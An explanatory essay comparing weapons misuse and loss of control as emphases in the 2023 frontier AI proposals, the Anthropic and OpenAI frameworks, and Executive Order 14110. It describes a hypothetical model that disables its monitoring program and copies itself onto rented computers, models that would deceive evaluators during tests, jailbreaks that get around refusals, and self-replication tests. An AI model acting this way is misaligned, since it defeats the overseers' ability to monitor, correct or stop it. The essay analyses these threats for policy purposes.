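# Weapons Misuse and Loss of Control in the Frontier AI Proposals of 2023

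## What are misuse and loss of control, and why does the choice between them matter?

In 2023, researchers, AI companies and governments put forward the first proposals to regulate the most capable AI models. Two dangers came up throughout these proposals. One was misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for example to make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. The other was loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intent in ways people cannot correct or stop. Biological weapons and cyberattacks became the familiar examples, and people who work on AI policy have argued ever since about whether those were the right dangers to worry about first.

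The choice matters because a rule that addresses one danger may do little about the other. Keeping a poisoner from getting an AI system's help, for example, does little about a system that nobody can switch off.

### Frontier AI

The proposals concern "frontier AI". *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can then adapt it to many tasks, as with the models behind ChatGPT. The definition includes the word "could" because developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and the authors wanted rules to apply before anyone knows whether a particular model is dangerous.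 They did not think the models then in use had capabilities this dangerous.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the international meeting held that November, defines frontier AI by performance, as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones available. By this definition, the best general-purpose model counts as frontier AI even if it is harmless. In practice, both definitions cover the same few systems, the most capable general-purpose models, which might have capabilities that threaten public safety. Both also mostly exclude specialised tools. Anderljung and colleagues thought that narrow models, such as one built to find toxic molecules, called for more targeted law.

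### How each harm would come about

Suppose a man with no training in biology wants to start an epidemic and asks a model for help. The model explains the steps, corrects his mistakes and suggests where to find materials. He makes a weapon, releases it, and people die. The plan could fail at many points: the model may refuse or give a false answer, a supplier may turn him away, or he may lack the manual skill for laboratory work. But if he succeeds, the model has done what its user wanted.

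Developers can limit what a malicious user gets from a model by training it to refuse harmful requests, watching accounts for suspicious behaviour, and restricting the riskiest abilities to customers whose identity they have checked. All of these safeguards can fail. In a short summary of the white paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager pointed out that users had repeatedly found ways of wording requests to get around refusals (jailbreaks), and that developers often cannot see the context that separates a harmful question from a legitimate one.

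Now suppose a company uses a model to do its software research. During training the model was rewarded for passing tests, and it picked up an aim that nobody intended, perhaps to keep its scores high by whatever means work. Such a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want is called misalignment. The model works faster than the staff can read, so they check only a small part of its output. One night it disables the program that monitors it and copies itself onto rented computers elsewhere, and by the time anyone notices, shutting down one machine won't stop it. In October 2023 this was hypothetical. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the November summit, said that no existing system could persist and replicate on its own, although some could do parts of the job.

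Loss of control involves no malicious user for refusals or account monitoring to stop. The damage may also happen before the company has sold the model to anyone, in which case a rule triggered by public release would come too late. Research on giving models the intended aims, tests for deception, and limits on training and on the company's internal use are more relevant here. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made the same distinction in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They asked for very strong controls against misuse and, separately, for strong assurance that a model will behave as its developers intend. They wrote that worrying test results should lead a developer to delay a training run or pause a current one, and that even a coding assistant meant only for the company's own engineers might need checking before use, since it could insert hidden flaws into their code.

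Testing a model for bad aims is harder than testing it for dangerous knowledge. An examiner can find out whether a model can explain a laboratory technique by asking it, but a model that would deceive its overseers might recognise the test and behave well until it ends. Shevlane and colleagues gave this as a reason not to rely on behaviour alone, and hoped that researchers would also learn to inspect a model's internal workings.

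Alignment is also only one way to keep control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system will stay controllable if it robustly pursues what its developers intend, but that developers might still control a misaligned system if their safety measures are good enough. In the story above, closer supervision would have saved the company even though the model's aims were wrong.

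Securing a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, helps protect against both misuse and loss of control. Training a frontier model is very expensive and running it costs far less, so a thief who copies the weights gets the capability without paying for the training, and can then try to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. The same security measures hinder a model that tries to copy itself to outside computers. Shevlane and colleagues therefore told developers to plan for threats from insiders, outsiders and the model itself. They suggested tightly limiting a model's network access and requiring two people to approve any change to the systems that run it.

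Misuse and loss of control can overlap. The UK discussion paper says that to actively reduce human control, an AI system would need both a disposition to do so and enough capability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition might come from misalignment, or from a malicious person who instructs the system to preserve itself at all costs, in which case misuse would cause the loss of control. The paper also describes a slower route, in which people hand over one decision after another because AI systems are cheaper or seem more reliable, until taking the decisions back becomes impractical. This could happen without any model resisting human control, and tests for deception would not catch it.

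Definitions of "loss of control" vary too. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) uses a scale that runs from "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily, to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and could include human extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) sets a higher bar, covering only cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) starts from the same definition. The severe end of the scale matters for the 2023 dispute because that is what people feared when they mentioned loss of control alongside biological weapons.

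Present harms, a third category, are those caused by AI already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation. They can occur without a terrorist or an AI beyond human control, when an ordinary system works badly or does what its owner wants. The categories still overlap, since the British discussion paper treats biased output as a kind of alignment problem, in which the system behaves in a way its developers did not intend.

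### Measuring help to an attacker

A model can describe a dangerous procedure without adding to the danger if people could find the same description with a web search. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have.

Suppose 100 people attempt a laboratory task with a search engine and 10 succeed. Another 100 people of similar background attempt it with a model, and 12 succeed. The uplift is 2 percentage points, or a factor of 1.2. Someone who tested only the second group could not calculate the uplift, because they would have no success rate for search engines to compare with. The evidence in late 2023 had roughly this limitation. British officials conceded in the discussion paper that it remained unclear whether frontier AI added anything to web search in this field, because studies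 did not yet control for web search.

The two ways of stating the result can leave very different impressions. If success rises from 1 person in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the model has tripled the rate but added only 0.2 percentage points. The difference could also be due to chance. If 10 people succeed in one group of 100 and 12 in another, the gap could easily be luck. By the usual statistical conventions, a researcher would need about 3,800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference between 10% and 12%.

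Uplift is one part of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing technology already allows. The other parts are how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage a successful one would do. Researchers can measure uplift by comparing people who use the model with people who have only a search engine. They can't do this for loss of control, which involves no attacker, so they have to study the model itself to see whether it deceives, resists shutdown or could copy itself.

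### The events of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The institute is a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology. The letter gave its reasons as questions about machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might one day replace people, and the "loss of control of our civilization". None of the questions concerned weapons. The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols that outsiders would audit. They also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and liability for harm. The letter's page lists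 31,810 signatures.

The second public appeal was a single sentence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced it on 30 May. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not. The sentence doesn't explain how AI might cause extinction, so a signatory could have had in mind an engineered plague or a machine that escapes its makers. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war doesn't clarify which, because it concerns the scale of the danger.

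On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which included security testing before release. Eight more joined on 12 September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). On 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on the training, testing and security of their most powerful models. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal attention since then from AI safety to AI security.

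The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which expresses shared concern about both intentional misuse of frontier AI and unintended problems of control. The hosts had chosen those two subjects in advance. They left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other international bodies and national policy, but said that leaving these topics out did not make them less important.

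### What "well aimed" would mean

Whether the emphasis on weapons misuse was well aimed depends on four things, and they need not agree.

The size of the harm comes first because it was the reason for singling out frontier models. Shevlane and colleagues focused on harm that would kill tens of thousands of people, cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or disrupt the social and political order on a comparable scale. Size also includes permanence, since a society can recover from a terrible attack, but a loss of control in the strict sense would by definition leave nobody able to put things right.

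Uuk and colleagues, three of whom list the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation, reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. They caution that loss of control may look less well supported than a risk with a simpler causal story, even when the danger is as great, and that a fully realistic test of the worst capabilities would be irresponsible to run. This caution applies to any comparison with weapons misuse. It is also fair to separate what people could have known in 2023 from what later studies found, because whether a guess was sensible doesn't depend on whether it turned out to be right.

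The third test is whether the proposed rules would reduce the harm, since rules can miss even a large, well-documented danger. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected their rules to bind only the few companies rich enough to build frontier models. Such rules would help little against an attacker who can get the same instructions from a library as from a model, or who has already downloaded a capable model.

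Focusing on one risk can also alienate allies and leave less attention for other risks, since officials have limited time and legislatures pass few laws. On the summit's first day, Vice President Kamala Harris asked in a speech at the US embassy in London whether a faulty algorithm that throws an old man off his health plan is not existential for him. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank reported that most of the civil society groups in town had gathered at the British Library because the organisers had not invited them to Bletchley Park. Some civil rights and labour advocates saw the summit's narrow scope as corporate capture of AI safety, and any later regulation might need their support.

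## Did the 2023 proposals really centre on weapons misuse?

The 2023 proposals centred only partly on weapons misuse. They usually put weapons and cyberattacks first among their examples, and the one document with legal force gave government agencies much more work on those dangers than on loss of control. But every document also listed loss of control, or some ability that a model would need to escape control. The most exact test that any of their writers had published by the autumn was of whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help.

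### The nine documents

Nine documents cover most of what researchers, companies and governments proposed in 2023. Researchers wrote three of them. In May, Shevlane and colleagues published a paper on testing models, and in July, Anderljung and colleagues published a white paper on regulation. In October, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, on how governments and companies should prepare for AI systems that act on their own.

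Companies wrote two of the proposals. On 19 September, Anthropic (2023) adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for its own models. In December, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which serves a similar purpose.

Governments published the other four. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the promises seven companies made in July. The UK government's discussion paper and the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) both came out in the last week of October, and the Bletchley Declaration followed on 1 November.

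Only the executive order had legal force. The July promises were voluntary, and the companies meant to keep them until regulation on the same subjects took effect. The countries at Bletchley encouraged developers to be open about their plans. The British discussion paper opens with a notice that it is not government policy. Anthropic and OpenAI had written their own rules and could change them.

| Document (2023) | Biological and similar weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Other harms |
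|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May | An example within one of nine dangerous capabilities | First of the nine | Deception, situational awareness and self-proliferation among the nine; separate tests of alignment | Persuasion and political strategy among the nine; structural risks and plain incompetence out of scope |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July | First of four examples | Third of the four | Fourth of the four; developers to assess controllability | Disinformation second of the four; harms from current systems left to other policies |
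| White House commitments, July | First testing topic | Second testing topic | Tool use and self-replication as testing topics | Bias, privacy, labelling of AI-made content |
| Anthropic, September | Main example of misuse; tests in development | Named as misuse; tests to follow | Autonomous replication, with a 50% threshold | Left to the company's other work |
| Bengio and colleagues, October | Help with pandemic pathogens, one of three abilities to test for | Breaking into computers, another of the three | Most of the discussion of risk; self-replication among the three | Injustice, manipulation, surveillance, power in few hands |
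| UK government discussion paper, October | Under "misuse" | Under "misuse" | One of three main headings | Bias, jobs and unreliable information; market concentration |
| White House order, October | First limb of the legal definition; several agency tasks | Second limb; several agency tasks | Third limb; self-replication in company reports | Workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy |
| UK government, Bletchley Declaration, November | Biotechnology as an area of special concern | Another area of special concern | Named beside misuse | Bias, privacy, disinformation |
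| OpenAI, December | One of four tracked categories | One of the four | "Model autonomy", one of the four | Persuasion, one of the four |

A proposal can give a risk attention in at least four ways: by listing it, leading with it as an example, setting a test or threshold for it, or requiring someone to act on it. A requirement is better evidence of the writers' priorities than a place on a list, because meeting it takes money and staff. But officials may also leave a risk without requirements because nobody yet knows what to require.

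### What the authors listed

Shevlane and colleagues drew up the longest list of dangerous capabilities. Only one of the nine, weapons acquisition, is about weapons, with building a biological weapon as an example. The others include long-term planning, building new AI systems, and recognising when the model is being tested. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that most of the nine were offensive abilities, useful for influencing people or threatening security, and that a few would mainly help a misaligned system avoid oversight.

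They did not sort the list into misuse and loss of control, and doing so would have been hard. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming it was misused, misaligned, or both. A model that can break into computers could help a criminal, and it could also use the same skill to escape its developer's network. The British officials discussed hacking in their chapters on misuse and on loss of control. So a document that emphasises cyber danger does not necessarily emphasise misuse.

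The UK government's text of the Bletchley Declaration is ambiguous in the same way. After naming misuse and problems of control, the signatories said they were especially concerned by "such risks" in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. Read literally, the phrase covers accidents with autonomous systems as well as attacks by people, but a quick reader will probably take "biotechnology" to mean biological weapons.

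The British discussion paper has separate headings for misuse, loss of control and societal harms. It also lists the concentration of the AI market in a few firms as something that might make various risks worse. It reports disagreement among experts about both biological weapons and loss of control, but describes loss of control more sceptically, calling the catastrophic version "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". By contrast, it states that frontier AI will "almost certainly" keep making things easier for less skilled attackers.

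The White House commitments come closest to omitting loss of control. The companies promised to test whether models could replicate themselves and what models could do with tools, including control of physical equipment, but the text doesn't mention a model with aims of its own.

### Which examples came first

Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of capabilities dangerous enough to regulate. A model might let a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons, produce persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, give attackers unprecedented hacking abilities, or evade human control through deception. The shorter list in their introduction omitted only hacking, so it still included evading human control.

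The proposals' footnotes suggest why weapons came first. They cite experiments on weapons misuse. One research group set a drug-discovery system to look for poisons, and it proposed over 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons. Another connected a language model to the internet and a remotely operated laboratory, and reported that the model was in some cases willing to plan and carry out the synthesis of illegal drugs and chemical weapons. The case for loss of control rested only on a conditional argument that if future systems became both able and inclined to deceive people, controlling them could be extremely hard, and that although it was unclear whether models would develop that way, it would be rash to dismiss the possibility.

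The experimental evidence is weaker than it looks. Both experiments concerned chemistry, not biology, and the drug-discovery system was a narrow tool of the kind the authors had excluded from their definition of frontier AI.

Misuse was also much of the argument for having regulation at all. "Frontier AI Regulation" gave three reasons why frontier models needed special rules: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use, and a model can spread quickly to people who will remove its safeguards. The last two reasons are mostly about misuse, while the first applies to any danger.

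Biology also came first in the White House commitments, in Anthropic's policy and in the executive order. Shevlane and colleagues, the Bletchley signatories and OpenAI put cybersecurity first. The leading examples of 2023 were mostly about misuse, but they were not all about biology.

Bengio and colleagues are the clear exception. They mentioned criminals and terrorists in one sentence. After a few lines on injustice, surveillance and power in the hands of a few, they spent most of their discussion of risk on autonomous systems, which might win people's trust, raise money, copy themselves across the world's servers and plant flaws in the software that runs banks and armies. They also described companies and governments handing decisions to AI systems because their competitors were doing so. They mentioned biological weapons in this passage as something an AI system might itself threaten people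 with in a conflict.

One of the authors, commenting online, said that nobody from industry had taken part. The authorship of the papers doesn't support the idea that people from AI companies preferred to talk about weapons and independent academics about loss of control. Thirteen of the May paper's 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and the paper proposed more tests for misaligned models than any other proposal that year. Bengio was one of the other eight. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto signed both the October paper and the July white paper.

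### Tests and thresholds

Loss of control received more attention here. Anderljung and colleagues asked developers to assess a model's dangerous capabilities and how controllable it is before releasing it. Shevlane and colleagues listed behaviours to look for, such as resisting shutdown, seeking power, pursuing long-term goals that nobody gave the model, and being drawn into colluding with other AI systems against people.

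Anthropic came closest to setting a numerical threshold. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms, and placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. A new model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It would also reach level 3 if it showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own, which Anthropic defined as an overall success rate of 50% on a list of tasks.

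Anthropic set a numerical threshold for autonomy but not for misuse. It called biological weapons its "first area of effort", but its staff were still developing the tests with outside specialists and planned to start on other weapons and cyberattacks later. They added that experts still disagreed about how such attacks would happen.

The safeguards at level 3, by contrast, mainly address misuse. Anthropic promised to protect the model's weights well enough that criminals could not steal them and governments could do so only at significant expense, to detect misuse automatically, to respond to jailbreaks within a set time, and to release the model only if expert testers found no risk of catastrophe. Better security would also hinder a model trying to escape, but the other measures mainly protect against bad users. A model could therefore reach level 3 because it was good at replicating itself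 and then receive safeguards designed largely for misuse. The strongest protection against loss of control was a promise to stop training if the required security was not ready.

OpenAI's framework treated weapons misuse and loss of control more evenly, with the same limits for both. The company would grade each model from low to critical in cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. It would not release a model that still scored above medium in any category after safeguards, and it would stop developing one that still scored critical.

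The White House commitments set no threshold for any risk. The companies promised to pay significant attention to five topics, including weapons, hacking and self-replication, but they did not promise to hold back a model found to be dangerous in any of them.

The tests for loss of control also covered only part of the danger. Anthropic's replication tasks measure whether a model could sustain itself if nobody tried to stop it, and the company noted that this assumption limits the risk significantly. A model's score would not show its aims, including whether it would try to escape. This gap is smaller for weapons, because a human attacker supplies the intention. Among the nine documents, only the May paper has a detailed proposal for testing intentions as well as abilities, and the research it described had barely begun.

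### The executive order

President Biden's order uses all four kinds of emphasis, and they do not match. It created a legal category called the dual-use foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The definition has three limbs, each an example of such a risk:

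- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

A model could qualify under any one of them. The drafters had probably read the July white paper, because their wording about human control is nearly identical to its fourth example. They kept three of its four examples, leaving out disinformation, and added nuclear and radiological weapons.

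The reporting rules also covered misuse and autonomy. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department had 90 days to introduce the rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would write guidance on the safety tests whose results companies had to report. Until that guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any tests they had carried out on four subjects: help for terrorists and other non-state groups seeking biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

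Two of the four are about misuse, and the other two are at least partly about autonomy. But the interim rule covered only tests that a company had already chosen to run, so a company that had never checked whether its model could replicate itself had no results on that to report.

The interim rules required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The order also required reports on computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second. Running at full theoretical speed, such a cluster would need about 11 and a half days to reach the general threshold and about 17 minutes to reach the biological one. The rules set no lower threshold for models designed to act autonomously.

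The difference is greatest in the tasks the president gave agencies. The section on CBRN threats has "a particular focus on biological weapons". The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to study how people could misuse AI to make CBRN weapons and to recommend rules to the president. The Defense Department had 120 days to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

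The most detailed provisions concerned DNA. Companies make DNA to order: a customer sends a genetic sequence and receives the molecule. Screening means checking whether the sequence comes from something dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The order set out the following steps:

1. Within 180 days, the White House science office would write a framework for screening, with criteria for identifying dangerous sequences and methods for checking that the screening worked.
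2. Over the same period, NIST would begin working with the industry on technical standards.
3. Within 180 days of the framework, agencies that fund life-science research would require the researchers they fund to buy only from suppliers that followed it.
4. Homeland Security would develop tests to find weaknesses in the screening and report on the results every year.

The framework would only "encourage" suppliers to screen, and the pressure to do so would come from customers with federal grants. A private buyer with no federal money could still go to a supplier that did not screen. Even so, the plan had deadlines, named officials and a way to find out whether it was working. It would also help against an attacker who learned what to order from a textbook or a colleague, because screening happens at the point of purchase. In principle it would obstruct an AI system that tried to order a pathogen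 itself, although its stated purpose was to prevent misuse.

Several agencies also had to work on cyber threats. The Commerce Department had to propose rules making American cloud companies report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The Treasury had to publish advice for banks, and the Defense and Homeland Security departments had to try out AI tools for finding flaws in government software. The Energy Department had to build tests for nuclear, biological and chemical threats and for threats to energy and infrastructure.

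No agency had a separate task on models that evade human control. NIST could have covered such models in its testing guidance, because the order's definition of testing included "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" as well as misuse. But the order left that decision to NIST, whereas it explicitly called for work on biology and hacking.

Part of the reason is practical. Suppliers were already selling DNA to order, so officials could start getting them to screen it, but there was no reliable test for deception in a model that officials could have required companies to pass. This doesn't explain everything, though, because the president commissioned a study on AI and biosecurity without waiting for a solution, and he could have commissioned one on loss of control.

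The order as a whole did not centre on weapons either. Safety and security is the first of its eight principles, and the others include the interests of workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. The order also cites discrimination in hiring, housing and health care as a harm that AI had already made worse. Its focus on weapons and hacking is in the part about the most capable models.

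### Why readers disagreed

Many people knew these documents only from speeches, press releases and news reports. A speaker usually has time for one or two examples, and an engineered plague is easier to describe in a sentence than a misaligned model.

The summaries have the same slant. On the first page of the July commitments, the White House says that companies must assess biological, cybersecurity and societal risks. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a client briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the accompanying fact sheet described "biosecurity and cybersecurity" as among the most significant sources of AI risk. The companies' promise to test for self-replication first appears in the fourth bullet point under the first commitment.

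Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), similarly names both kinds of catastrophe but gives an example only for misuse, terrorists or governments using a model to create biological weapons. It describes the other kind in general terms, as models causing destruction by acting against their designers' intent. The 50% threshold is in the policy itself, not the announcement.

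In Britain, the emphasis on misuse varied between papers. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* introduced three papers. One, the discussion paper, covered societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Another, which drew on intelligence assessments, was about how generative AI would strengthen people who already posed a threat. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), the first roundtable was on misuse, including biosecurity and cybersecurity, and a later one was on loss of control. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, gave misuse and loss of control equal weight in its recommendations for the summit.

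Careful readers of the full texts could still disagree, because the definitions and company thresholds almost always include loss of control alongside misuse, while the tasks and deadlines set for officials mostly concern biology and hacking.

Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues belonged to the second group. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the revised version of their paper, which *Science* published in May 2024, they wrote that existing governance initiatives "barely address autonomous systems". This was seven months after the executive order had included evading human control in its definition. They wanted outside auditors to have access from the start of a model's development, and governments to be ready to halt systems that could escape control, and a definition provides neither. They also complained that governments lacked the means to prevent misuse, so they did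 not think the weapons rules were adequate either.

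## Why did biological weapons become the leading argument?

Biological weapons became the leading argument because specialists brought officials a concrete warning when officials were ready to hear one. Governments had just come through a pandemic, they employed people to prevent the next one, and politicians in both American parties worried about terrorists. No loss-of-control disaster had ever happened, and no government office was responsible for preventing one. Some people also raised biological weapons hoping that rules written for them would later cover other dangers. By October 2023, critics were accusing parts of the AI safety community of hiding what its members feared most.

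### How the warning reached officials

In an early example, a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chatbots found detailed laboratory protocols, explained how to fix problems with them, and advised anyone without the skills to bring in outside organisations. *Science* reported on the exercise. According to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a string of reports followed and helped bring the subject to senior policymakers. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, repeated the warning about biological weapons before the Bletchley summit.

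Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. His *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) sorted AI risks by when he expected them. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems. Within two or three years, AI systems might be good enough at science for people to misuse them for large-scale destruction, particularly through biology. Further off, more autonomous systems might become hard to control and, at the extreme, threaten humanity. Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on the next two to three years, which he thought had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity", according to Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023).

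Amodei's evidence came from a six-month study that Anthropic carried out with biosecurity experts. He said that some steps in causing harm with biology require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The researchers found that AI systems could fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that, if progress continued, there was a substantial risk that systems would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years unless developers added safeguards.

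The alarming part of the testimony was a forecast. Amodei described the study only in outline, because the details could be dangerous, and offered senators a private briefing. He said that the officials and researchers he had already briefed all found the results disquieting, but the public had no way to check whether their concern was justified.

Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reported that Anthropic hired Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, to spend more than 150 hours red-teaming its chatbot Claude, trying to get harmful biological information out of it. Rocco Casagrande, the firm's managing director, told Semafor that the models were far more capable at science than he had expected.

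Casagrande also briefed White House officials in 2023. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), he brought a box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube that held a dozen test tubes of ingredients. A chatbot had given him the recipe, and the ingredients could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly.

The demonstration gave officials limited evidence. Assembling the ingredients is a large part of the difficulty, and officials couldn't tell from the box whether a beginner would manage it. Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, could tell a good answer from a bad one, which a beginner might not be able to do. The officials also couldn't see how much of the recipe he would have found without the chatbot.

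The briefing and Amodei's testimony were probably not independent evidence either. Both seem to have drawn on the same consultancy's work, so an official who heard both warnings may have had less confirmation than it appeared.

Other specialists were more doubtful. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union, told Semafor that people tend to imagine technology advancing in a straight line and forget the difficulties its users face. Semafor's reporter found that AI researchers who worried about biological weapons rarely mentioned such arguments. The officials who watched Casagrande's demonstration heard from someone who had tested chatbots, and they might have formed a different impression if they had heard from people who had studied why weapons programmes struggle.

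Money also helped spread the argument about biological weapons. Open Philanthropy, a foundation linked to the effective altruism movement, funded think tanks and programmes that placed staff in congressional offices, according to the news report *DC vs. Silicon Valley*.

By November, politicians could mention the danger of biological weapons without explaining it. In her London speech on the first day of the summit, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Vice President Harris (2023) spoke of "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions". She mentioned them alongside AI-enabled cyberattacks and said that people often call such threats the "existential threats of AI". She did not mention loss of control, although many researchers, and Amodei in July, had used "existential" to include machines that escape human control. She then extended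 the word to harms from AI already in use.

### Why the example suited governments

Governments had spent decades worrying about terrorists and hostile states, and AI would make these familiar enemies more dangerous. Worrying about loss of control required officials to imagine software with aims that nobody had given it. Amodei acknowledged to the senators that the long-term risks he described might sound like science fiction.

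Biological attacks have been rare. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, but few later attacks come to mind, and the attackers known in 2023 had mostly used other methods. CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, wrote in a workshop summary that the near-total absence of such attacks has no good explanation, since the technical barriers seem low. If those barriers are low, others that AI does not affect, such as a moral taboo or a preference for bombs, may prevent many attacks. An argument that AI makes biology easier would then overstate the danger.

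Covid-19 made the consequences of a biological attack easy to picture, because senators had already seen a virus close schools and fill hospitals. CGSR recalled that in 2024 American biosecurity policy still had clear direction and momentum from the pandemic response.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, and the U.S. government also had staff responsible for dealing with biological threats. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Washington Post, reported that by the end of President Biden's term about 30 people worked on a White House biosecurity team that coordinated federal agencies and advised senior officials. Such a team could add AI to its existing work. In the summer of 2023, no federal agency was responsible for keeping AI systems under human control. Harris announced an AI Safety Institute in her London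 speech, but its task was to write standards for testing models in general.

The argument also appealed to both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record of Amodei's hearing, *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), lists three Democrats and two Republicans as present. Reuters reported the reaction under the headline *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, and Fox News also led with the weapons warning. Regulating bias was more divisive because the parties disagree about what counts as discrimination, whereas hardly anyone in Congress would oppose keeping pathogens from terrorists.

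The senators had other interests too. In Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, one speaker wants to protect American workers, families and consumers from companies that threaten to become a law unto themselves. The two parties could agree on biology, even though it wasn't every senator's main concern.

Finally, the risk of biological weapons seemed testable. Specialists could mark a model's answers, so Amodei could report a rough result. For loss of control, he could say only that Anthropic had tests for early warning signs and that non-profit organisations such as the Alignment Research Center were trying to develop tests of whether a system could escape. Marking answers is still a poor way to measure danger, because a model may give correct advice that a novice cannot follow or an expert does not need.

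### What congressional staff heard

Advocates had a practical reason to talk about something else if officials would have dismissed loss of control. One detailed account, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, suggests that congressional staff were more open to discussing that risk than many advocates assumed. It describes between 50 and 70 meetings with staff in May and June 2023, held by a person who uses the online name Orpheus and was then working on AI policy at the Center for AI Safety.

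Orpheus had expected people to laugh at the idea of extinction. Most had no firm views on AI and were grateful to meet someone who could answer basic questions. Some said they could see how AI might threaten global security, and a few were already worried about machines like Skynet, the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films.

However, Orpheus didn't test how they would respond to a sustained argument about loss of control. The subject came up in a longer list of dangers and was rarely the main point of a meeting. Looking back, Orpheus would probably have emphasised it more.

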